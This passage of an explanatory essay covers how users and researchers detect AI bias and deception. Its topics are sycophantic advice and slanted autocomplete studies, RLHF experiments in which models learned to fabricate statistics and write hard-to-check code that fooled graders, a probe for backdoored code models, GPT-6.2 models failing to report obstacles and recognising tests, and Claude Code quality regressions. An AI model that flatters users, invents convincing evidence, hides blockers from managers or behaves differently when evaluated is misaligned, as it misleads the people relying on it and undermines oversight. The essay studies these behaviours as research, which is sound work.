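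Back-translation is an independent check only if the system translating the text back doesn't have access to the original. When a user asks a chatbot to translate its own Spanish back into English in the same conversation, it can copy the original English sentence. The user can avoid this by giving only the Spanish to a system from another company, although that system may make its own errors.

A bilingual person is usually a better check. Martos and colleagues note that US rules forbid automated translation of medical documents without human review when accuracy is essential. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* reports that most patients who prefer another language still receive instructions in English, and that clinicians who do attempt a translation often turn informally to tools such as Google Translate. Even a brief review could catch the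 worst errors, such as a wrong dose, because competent translators will agree on how many tablets the patient should take even though they may choose different Spanish words for "tablet".

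## Opinion and personal advice, where bias shows only across many answers

Even an expert reviewer cannot tell from a single piece of personal advice whether the adviser is biased if a fair adviser might well have said the same, because the bias lies in how often the adviser favours one side. By contrast, a bilingual reviewer can find a wrong dose in a single translation.

Suppose a woman misses her sister's birthday dinner to finish some work, and they quarrel. She asks an AI assistant whether she was wrong, and it replies that she had good reasons. Some sensible friends would agree and others wouldn't. The reply is a problem only if the assistant would have told almost anyone the same thing, including the sister. That would be sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. A writing assistant can be biased in a similar way. Each sentence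 it suggests about the death penalty may be reasonable, even though nearly all its suggestions support the same side.

### What one verdict reveals

Suppose a fair assistant sides with the user in half of evenly balanced disputes, and a sycophantic one in 90%. One favourable verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. Favourable verdicts in ten separate disputes have a combined ratio of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The table shows how different records would affect a user who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the assistant is sycophantic.

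| Favourable verdicts | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the assistant is sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 5 of 5 | 19 | 50% |
| 8 of 10 | 4.4 | 19% |
| 9 of 10 | 40 | 68% |
| 10 of 10 | 357 | 95% |

The woman has only one dispute, so she sees only the first row. Asking about it ten times would not help, because a fair assistant that thought she was right would keep saying so. Verdicts from other people's conversations could fill in the rest, but she can't read them. The company that runs the assistant can look for the pattern in its logs. Researchers can look for it by submitting thousands of disputes and pooling the answers, as they do to test which model a provider is serving.

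Even a user who asks about ten disputes might not recognise the pattern. People usually describe a dispute from their own side, and may ask for advice mainly when they have a good case. If a fair assistant would side with this user 80% of the time, ten favourable verdicts have a likelihood ratio of only 3.2 and raise her suspicion to about 15%. She would need to know how often she is in the right to interpret her record.

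The knee patient found Dr Ames's advice surprising, but a sycophantic verdict is usually the one the user hoped for. If the woman expects to hear that she was right, a fair assistant will surprise her in half of her disputes and a sycophantic one in only a tenth. If she checks only the answers that surprise her, she will check the fair assistant five times as often as the sycophantic one.

### Writing assistants that favour one side

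In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a writing assistant, based on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. With half of these participants, a hidden instruction made the assistant argue that social media is good for society, and with the other half that it is bad. Independent raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended side.

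Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for its side in any given sentence. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Both shifts in opinion were modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

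Few participants noticed the slant. When the assistant's suggestions matched their opinion, 10% disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". When the suggestions opposed their opinion, 30% disagreed, but more than half still agreed.

Participants who received several suggestions had more evidence than the woman with one dispute. If a balanced assistant would support each side half the time, five suggestions in a row for the same side are about 15 times as probable from an assistant that supports that side 86% of the time. But a tool that completes sentences is supposed to continue what the writer has begun, so someone who criticises social media and is offered more criticism can reasonably think the assistant is continuing their argument. This may be why participants noticed the slant less when they agreed with it, although they may also just find their own opinions balanced.

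Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two later experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education, some with suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing. On a five-point scale, those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than those who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

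Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, which had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone do not seem to explain the whole shift. *Reactive Writers* (2026) proposes that suggestions draw writers' attention to particular ideas while they are deciding what to say. Writers then rework those ideas in their own tone and with their own experiences. However, that study was not designed to establish causes.

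The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, took a liberal or conservative position depending on the topic. Participants who used it again moved towards its position, while the control group did not. This is better evidence that individuals changed their minds than the study by Jakesch and colleagues, which asked about earlier opinions only after the writing task.

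According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people who received the AI's suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. One suggestion argued that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Many honest opponents of the death penalty make that argument, so nobody could detect the AI's slant from that sentence alone.

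Most of these participants falsely believed that the assistant's suggestions were balanced, which probably made its arguments seem more representative than they were. That is a reason to see the effect as deception and not only as the ordinary persuasion that happens when people hear an argument. The deception concerned the assistant, and none of the participants necessarily came to believe anything false about standardised tests or the death penalty. The researchers produced the slant on purpose, but Jakesch and colleagues point out that a model can also be "opinionated by accident".

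### Advice on personal conflicts

The most prominent study of sycophantic advice is by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. It appeared as a preprint in October 2025 and in the journal *Science* the following March. Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They used three kinds of prompt:

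- On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did. This apparently means 48 percentage points, because the article gives each model's difference from a human rate of 39%.
- On 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. Cheng and colleagues had chosen only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer.
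- On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

They then ran three experiments on how such advice affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where Reddit users had ruled against them, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved. The table compares participants who received approval with those who received disapproval.

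| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying how human the reply sounded | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply was said to come from a person or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. In these messages, 75% apologised or admitted fault after receiving disapproving advice, compared with 50% after receiving approving advice.

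Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the live chat, they also trusted the approving chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the experiments with imagined conflicts, advice influenced people more when they thought the adviser was objective. As with the slanted suggestions, users seem to have mistaken a one-sided source for an impartial one.

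These experiments can't show how much the approving advice changed people's minds, because every participant received either approval or disapproval. Disapproval may have caused some of the difference by making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues considered a neutral condition, but found that people often read neutral replies as approving. A follow-up, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), included a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking a side.

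### Reddit verdicts as a standard

Counting endorsements shows that models are more approving than people. To show that they are too approving, researchers need a standard for when a user deserves approval, and Cheng and colleagues used the Reddit verdicts. One advantage of these verdicts is that the writer tells the story, usually in a way that favors the writer, so a verdict against the writer is reached despite that bias.

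But the forum's users are not representative of people in general, and a majority can be wrong about a moral question. Choosing only posts with a verdict against the writer also sets the human endorsement rate at 0%, although individual readers often disagree with the majority. In an experiment reported in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), 200 people judged posts where both the top Reddit comment and an AI model had blamed the writer, and they cleared the writer 27% of the time.

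A model that judged like one of these individuals rather than like the majority would therefore look sycophantic in about a quarter of cases. Cheng and colleagues found a much higher rate, 51%, but the two samples differ. Isley and colleagues used only posts where a model had also blamed the writer, so disagreement may be more common across all such posts. Cheng and colleagues report that their result held when they replaced Reddit verdicts with online workers' judgements.

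Another drawback of testing only posts where the forum blamed the writer is that an assistant that blamed everyone would get a perfect score. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore also counts how often a model blames writers whom the forum cleared.

### Hearing both sides of the same dispute

Researchers can rely less heavily on the forum by giving an assistant the same dispute twice, told once by each party. If it tells each party that they were not in the wrong, it is probably siding with whoever is talking. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, did this with 1,000 disputes and four assistants in spring 2026. They tested both the consumer apps and the interfaces developers use to build software.

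| Assistant | Cleared both parties in the consumer app | Cleared both parties through the developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

An assistant that judged each party's account separately and sided with the speaker 90% of the time would clear both parties in 81% of disputes. Only DeepSeek's developer interface came close to that rate, so the consumer apps were less biased than the sycophantic assistant in the illustration. Random variation is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the apps gave the same classification across three repeats in 91% of cases.

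Klem and Peters required a one-word verdict for or against the speaker, so an assistant that thought neither party had behaved badly had to clear both. Some of the verdicts that cleared both parties were therefore legitimate. But the forum had blamed one party in every dispute, so clearing both always contradicted its verdict.

The apps were more sycophantic than the developer interfaces for three of the four assistants. Most published tests of sycophancy use developer interfaces, but most people use the apps, so a user who reads that a model did well in a test may be talking to a more flattering version of it.

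Isley and colleagues tested newer models differently, comparing a model's verdict when the user told the story with its verdict on a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the model was as likely to become harsher on the user as more lenient, and a higher score means it tended to favour the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50. Llama 4 Scout, whose weights are public, scored 0.56, so its verdicts moved in the user's favour 12 percentage points more often than against.

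Newer models may therefore be fairer, but the two tests also measure different things. The third-person version still used the facts the user had chosen to include, while Klem and Peters's second telling gave the other party's side. Even if a model's answer doesn't depend on who is speaking, a one-sided story could still skew it.

The woman who missed the dinner could try Klem and Peters's method by writing her sister's account as fairly as possible and submitting it in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off. Suppose a fair assistant would clear both sisters in 10% of disputes. Clearing both would then have a likelihood ratio of 81 ÷ 10, or about 8, compared with 1.8 for a single favourable verdict. She would get some of the evidence that would otherwise take several disputes to collect, but only if she can describe her sister's reasons well.

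### Supportive language and favourable verdicts

Supportive advice can also be right. The woman may have had good reasons to miss the dinner. Even if she didn't, a sympathetic reply may do more than a harsh one to persuade her to apologise.

Isley and colleagues argue that some measures of sycophancy penalise sympathy. They took Reddit comments that blamed the poster and had a language model rewrite them to acknowledge the poster's perspective without changing the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 98% of cases but scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy, which count features such as validation and indirect criticism. People rated the rewrites 1.5 points better on a seven-point scale, and those who thought the poster was in the wrong preferred them at least as strongly.

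This objection is weaker against measures based on verdicts, such as the share of disputes where an assistant clears both parties, than against Klem and Peters's other results. For those, GPT-4o judged whether replies were too validating, too indirect or too accepting of the user's account. Of 100 replies, GPT-4o judged 53% too accepting, while two human raters put the figure at 31% and 36%.

Users may also find it hard to tell warmth from bias. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) separates an excited tone, which people tended to like, from an obsequious one, which they didn't. It also found a link between sycophancy and perceived empathy. A user who knows that honest and sycophantic advisers can both be kind learns little about an adviser's honesty from its kindness.

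People notice flattery in some conditions. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants rated the sycophancy of replies written at five levels, from critical to extremely sycophantic, and gave the more flattering replies higher ratings. But asking people about sycophancy draws their attention to it, and ordinary users don't have a set of graded replies to compare.

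### Why warnings do little

If people are influenced because they don't realise that an assistant is biased, telling them should help. Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by warning some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in opinion (Scientific American, *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*).

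*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for personal advice. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version added that this could harm relationships and well-being. Both versions slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective. Neither reliably changed how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

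A small benefit is still possible, because the plausible effects on how right people felt included reductions of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Every participant also talked to the sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't measure how much of the chatbot's influence there was to remove.

Uncertainty about how much honest answers vary may explain why people fail to notice a slant, but these results count against a simple version of the thesis, in which knowing about the slant protects them. Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or that the favoured arguments may come to mind more easily. A warning would not necessarily prevent either effect.

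The warnings also left out information that users would need to correct for the bias. A chatbot that "may agree" with people who are wrong also agrees with people who are right, so the woman can't learn from the banner whether she is right. If the chatbot would approve of her conduct either way, she should ignore its approval and return to what she thought before, which is hard after a long conversation about her reasons. Similarly, a writer who knows that suggestions favour one side still doesn't know which good arguments for the other side are missing.

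### Users who expect some flattery

Other evidence suggests that people can partly correct for a bias they are used to. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting the stock market or dividing a sum with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, for instance towards giving the stranger little or a lot. Some then decided without help, while others talked to an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic before deciding.

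The ordinary chatbot was biased, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Talking to it still brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people together less, but did not leave them further apart than if they had decided alone.

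Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so they still learn from the facts and counterarguments a chatbot provides. Extra flattery affects them because they don't expect it. Consistent with this, advice moved people who used AI at least weekly further from their initial leanings than it moved less frequent users. On this account, users are better protected when they have a good idea of an assistant's normal slant, and an assistant can mislead them by being more slanted than usual.

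Approving advice may have had such clear effects in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues because they compared it with disapproving advice, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot with no chatbot. The subject may matter too. In an investment task, a chatbot can supply facts that the user lacks, but in a quarrel nearly all its information comes from the user, so even a fair assistant may have little to offset a one-sided account.

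The studies' findings also seem to conflict on whether people like flattery. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer approval to disapproval but not want more of it from an assistant that already tends to agree with them. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models. The average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

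### How checking only surprises could reward agreement

Users' habit of checking surprising answers could make assistants more sycophantic. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, show this in a mathematical model of a company whose assistant is less reliable on some topic than advertised. The company wants users to believe its advertising, but gains nothing directly when the assistant agrees with them.

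Suppose a user thinks her flat is worth £300,000. The assistant weighs her opinion against its own evidence and estimates £340,000. In Cheng and Reshidi's terms, an answer of £320,000 would be sycophantic, because it is closer to the user's opinion than the assistant's estimate is, and an answer of £360,000 would be exaggerated.

If users are equally likely to check every answer, the company does best by exaggerating, because bold answers make an assistant look reliable. A highly reliable assistant has strong evidence, so its answers often differ greatly from what users think. But checks tend to expose a less reliable assistant, because its answers are usually further from the truth. If users check surprising answers often enough compared with unsurprising ones, the company can avoid some checks by moving at least some answers closer to what users already believe.

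The model assumes that the user's habits are fixed and that she knows how the company adjusts the assistant's answers. It doesn't show that any company has adopted such a strategy.

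## Answers trained to satisfy graders who cannot fully check them

An assistant can learn to mislead people without its maker intending it to. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a rater who can't fully check an answer has to judge it by how good it looks. Training then favours answers that look good, including some that are wrong.

### How training on human approval works

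Developers call the usual method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three steps:

1. People rate the assistant's answers, often by picking the better of two answers to the same question.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings, because asking a person about every answer would be too slow and expensive.
3. The assistant writes many more answers and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the assistant so that it becomes more likely to write answers like the ones that scored well.

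*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things one might want to increase: how often answers are correct, how often people approve of them, and how highly the reward model scores them. RLHF directly increases only the score. If the reward model has learned from raters who like confident or long answers, the assistant can raise its score by giving such answers. Sycophancy can arise in the same way if raters like to be agreed with.

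If some of the assistant's wrong answers happen to please raters, training makes answers of that kind more common. This can happen without the assistant intending anything and without anyone profiting from the false answers. The answers can still count as deception in the sense used here, because training rewarded them for being believed.

### Why uncertain graders reward convincing errors

Suppose a grader without medical training rates two answers about knee pain. Both recommend unusual treatments, but only one of the treatments works. If the grader can't tell which one, and knows only that good doctors sometimes recommend unusual treatments, the two answers will get similar ratings.

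A simple formula shows what this does to training. Let *c* be the share of the assistant's answers that are correct, *a* the share of correct answers that graders approve, and *f* the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then:

approval = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

The assistant can gain approval by being right more often, which raises *c*, or by making its wrong answers more convincing, which raises *f*. Each extra percentage point of correct answers adds only *a* − *f* points of approval. If graders approve right and wrong answers equally often, becoming more accurate doesn't increase the assistant's approval.

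The table compares two graders, using invented figures and an assistant that starts out right half the time.

| | Grader who can check well | Grader who can check poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (*a*) | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong answers approved (*f*) | 10% | 50% |
| Approval gained if correct answers rise by 10 points | 8 points | 2 points |
| Approval gained if acceptance of wrong answers rises by 10 points | 5 points | 5 points |

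With the first grader, the assistant gains more from accuracy. With the second, it gains more from persuasion.

Uncertainty about legitimate variation narrows the gap between *a* and *f* whether graders are lenient or strict. Lenient graders, who accept unusual answers because experts often differ, will also accept more wrong ones. Strict graders will reject some valid but unusual answers and teach the assistant to give conventional answers when a less common one would be better.

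The formula leaves out how hard each kind of improvement is. An assistant that can easily become more accurate may do so even when graders reward accuracy only a little.

### An experiment with hurried graders

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In a reading task, a small language model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages would take about 15 minutes to read. In a programming task, another small model wrote programs to solve coding problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

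The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model each time. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments about passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. This rule roughly imitated people in a pilot study, who had checked each program with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

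New graders then judged answers from before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which. The 35 reading graders, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 programming graders, all students who knew the programming language, had ten minutes per answer and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

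| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Grading errors, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Graders approved more answers after training, although accuracy barely improved. Their acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. These figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to the model getting different questions wrong.

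Reading graders used their full three minutes in both cases, and programming graders spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness can't explain the result either. The result also didn't come from a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of graders, depending on the row, made more mistakes after the model was trained.

Graders' sensitivity fell, meaning they became worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their grading errors rose, and with the specialised reward model they did worse than chance. A shift in criterion, or a greater willingness to accept any answer, would not explain the rise in errors. About half of the reading answers were correct, so such a shift would have added about as many right decisions as wrong ones.

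Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors fooled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not additional training itself.

### How the accepted errors changed

Before training, many of the model's wrong answers were easy to recognize as wrong. In one reading example, it began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, it usually argued for one answer throughout, even when that answer was wrong.

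Training also made the model better at inventing evidence. The untrained model's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, the trained model wrongly answered that publishers would get more money, citing fabricated statistics about the British and Australian economies. A grader agreed because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". In other cases, the model quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even graders who looked them up could be misled. Some arguments were coherent but contained a subtle causal error.

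Programs changed in similar ways. Incorrect programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a grader wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the grader's tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its grader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but graders could easily find its mistake in a short, clearly separated function. The trained model had written hard-to-follow nested loops. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that graders looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

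So training made wrong answers less surprising, removing many of the surprises that had helped graders notice errors. This differs from the knee example, where a surprising answer was less informative because honest doctors varied widely. If honest sources surprise a user 10% of the time, and deceptive ones do so 20% of the time instead of 80%, the likelihood ratio of a surprise falls from 8 to 2.

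The errors that remain after training tend to be the ones graders miss. A user who knows about as much as the graders did will probably miss them too, and may spend less than three minutes checking. Wen and colleagues point out that these errors can also mislead developers who spot-check a few answers into believing their model has improved.

### Flaws in the training

The experiment was influential partly because Wen and colleagues presented the training as ordinary. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that it was. They examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models were never given the passages the questions were about, so the models could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text.

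The reading model itself saw only about the first tenth of a typical passage during training, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to determine the correct answer in 86 to 88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to give the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. Because it could not learn to answer correctly, it could improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

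The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged the model to write the dense code that graders found hard to follow.

Chandna and colleagues then retrained a reading model with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the newer model but went back to the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

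According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as deliberate and realistic, since human graders often can't read everything relevant either. But Wen and colleagues' paper hadn't mentioned the missing information, and a company training a model to answer questions about a document would normally show the model the document.

The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three models, which was not the one behind the 24.1-point rise, and they didn't repeat the human grading. A model that is right 72% of the time still makes errors, and those errors may have become more convincing during training. Their experiment shows that *c* in the formula can rise a long way when models and graders have the information they need, but it doesn't show what happens to *f*.

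Wen and colleagues' human results therefore support a narrower conclusion than their title suggests. A model trained against a grader that couldn't check its answers misled people who tried hard and had money at stake. It is still unclear how often ordinary training has this effect. The solution on the reading task was to supply the missing passage, but much personal advice has no such text to check against.

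Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people. They say this has already happened in commercial systems, but because of training on feedback from users rather than hired graders. Companies can give hired graders instructions, time and reference material, while a user who clicks a thumbs-up button often has none of these.

### Lack of time and uncertainty about the range

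The graders lacked time, which is a different problem from not knowing how much valid answers can differ. Each reading question had one correct answer, and the graders had the passage needed to find it. With half an hour each, most could probably have done so. The people who originally determined the correct answers used the same passages without a time limit.

Programming fits the thesis a little better, because many different programs can solve the same problem. A grader can't tell by looking at tangled code whether it is faulty or merely written in an unfamiliar style. But the graders knew what each program had to do and could run it, so they had an independent standard even if they lacked the time to apply it thoroughly.

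An experiment could separate the two problems by using questions with several valid answers, such as those about common medical complaints. An expert panel would decide beforehand which answers were acceptable. Some graders would have three minutes per answer and others as long as they liked. Half of each group would first see how widely the experts' answers to other questions differed, which would show them the normal range without giving away the answers they had to judge. The researchers would then train a separate assistant on the ratings from each of the four resulting groups, and compare how often new graders accepted each assistant's errors.

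If graders miss errors because they lack time, assistants trained by unhurried graders should produce fewer convincing errors, however much those graders knew about the range of legitimate answers. If graders miss errors because they are unsure of that range, seeing the experts' answers should help even the hurried graders, while extra time alone should do little. No known study has made this comparison.

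### Helping graders find errors

One way to reduce convincing errors is to detect them inside the model. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a certain trigger. On the programs from Wen and colleagues' RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. This model may have had no internal sign of deception, as one would expect if its errors were unintentional, or the probe may have measured the wrong thing.

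Another approach is to give graders better help, for example from AI systems that criticise an answer, write tests for it or argue against it. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom tried such aids on subtle, misleading errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) applies debate to training in which AI systems supply the feedback. In reward hacking, a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure.

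Debate should widen the gap between *a* and *f* when an opponent can point to decisive evidence, such as a sentence in a passage that refutes an answer. It may help less when competent people disagree about the question, because an opponent can also find respectable objections to a valid answer. A judge who doesn't know how much disagreement is normal may then mark down both answers.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes hindsight simulation, in which feedback accounts for what would probably happen after the user acted on an answer. This could expose a confident recommendation for a product that doesn't do what the buyer needs. It would help less with credence goods such as the knee operation, because the patient couldn't learn more from a simulated recovery than from a real one.

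### Obstacles that reports leave out

An assistant can mislead by leaving something out as well as by making false statements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the two new models did about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

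Suppose a manager asks an assistant to summarise sales figures from twelve branches, and one branch's file is missing. The assistant summarises the other eleven and doesn't mention the gap. The report is fluent, and every number in it may be correct. Nothing in it is surprising enough to make the manager check it. To notice the problem, the manager would have to remember that there should be twelve branches or know roughly what the total should be.

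Honest reports also leave things out. A colleague summarising a week's work omits most of what happened, and few managers would want to hear about every file that took two attempts to open. A user who doesn't know which difficulties an honest report would normally mention can't learn much from a report that mentions none.

A report that mentions no obstacle is only weak evidence that an assistant is hiding something, as some invented figures show. Suppose an assistant meets a serious obstacle in 10% of the tasks a manager gives it. An honest assistant always reports the obstacle, while a less honest one reports it half the time. The honest assistant will then mention no obstacle in 90% of its reports and the less honest one in 95%, so a report without one has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favor of dishonesty. Twenty such reports in a row have a combined ratio of only about 3. The manager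 can work this out only by knowing that obstacles arise in about 10% of tasks. Otherwise, twenty reports without obstacles may just suggest that the tasks were easy.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but we can't tell from the heading whether the models intended to mislead anyone. Training may have rewarded them for leaving out obstacles, if graders preferred reports of finished work and couldn't see what had gone wrong. A model might also leave out an obstacle because it misjudges what the user wants to know.

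The tests may also understate the problem, because a model that recognises a test might report obstacles more carefully than it would in ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, highlights OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, and expects tests to become more misleading over time.

OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Telling an assistant to report every obstacle makes it harder for the assistant to dismiss one as too minor to mention. A manager could get a similar benefit by asking which of the twelve files the assistant opened, because that question has only one correct answer, which the manager can compare with the folder.

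## Claude in 2026: ordinary fluctuation, hidden limits and accusations of sabotage

Users of Anthropic's assistant Claude complained three times in 2026 that it was giving them worse work than it could, or might do so without their knowledge. In the spring, they noticed the side effects of three product changes. In June, they objected to a policy of weakening some answers without telling the recipients. In November, they accused Claude of sabotage, which Anthropic denied and nobody has demonstrated.

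Suspicions of tampering are hard to settle because users rarely know how good an answer Claude could have given. Claude may do a task well on one attempt and badly on the next. Ordinary errors and legitimate variation can both explain a bad answer, so one more bad answer is weak evidence of tampering.

### Three product changes in March and April

Claude Code is a tool in which Claude reads, writes and tests a programmer's files. In March, some users began to complain that it had become less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes. The changes affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the interface that developers use to build their own software on Claude.

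| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude spent less effort on reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Faster answers that users found less intelligent |
| Claude Code cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug kept clearing it at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had made earlier choices |
| A standing instruction told Claude to write less | 16 to 20 April | Worse code |

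Anthropic's tests had partly revealed the first problem. They showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, which Anthropic judged a good trade. It announced the change inside the product and later added notices about the setting, but most users kept the new default. They may have preferred it or not known what they were giving up.

The second change passed code reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the tool displayed Claude's reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see enough of the surrounding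 code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

Anthropic tested the third change for several weeks and saw no decline. During the investigation, it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic had begun looking into complaints in early March, but found them "challenging to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback at first". Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. Some users complain about any product, so Anthropic, much like the knee patient, could not easily tell whether it was getting more complaints than a sound product would.

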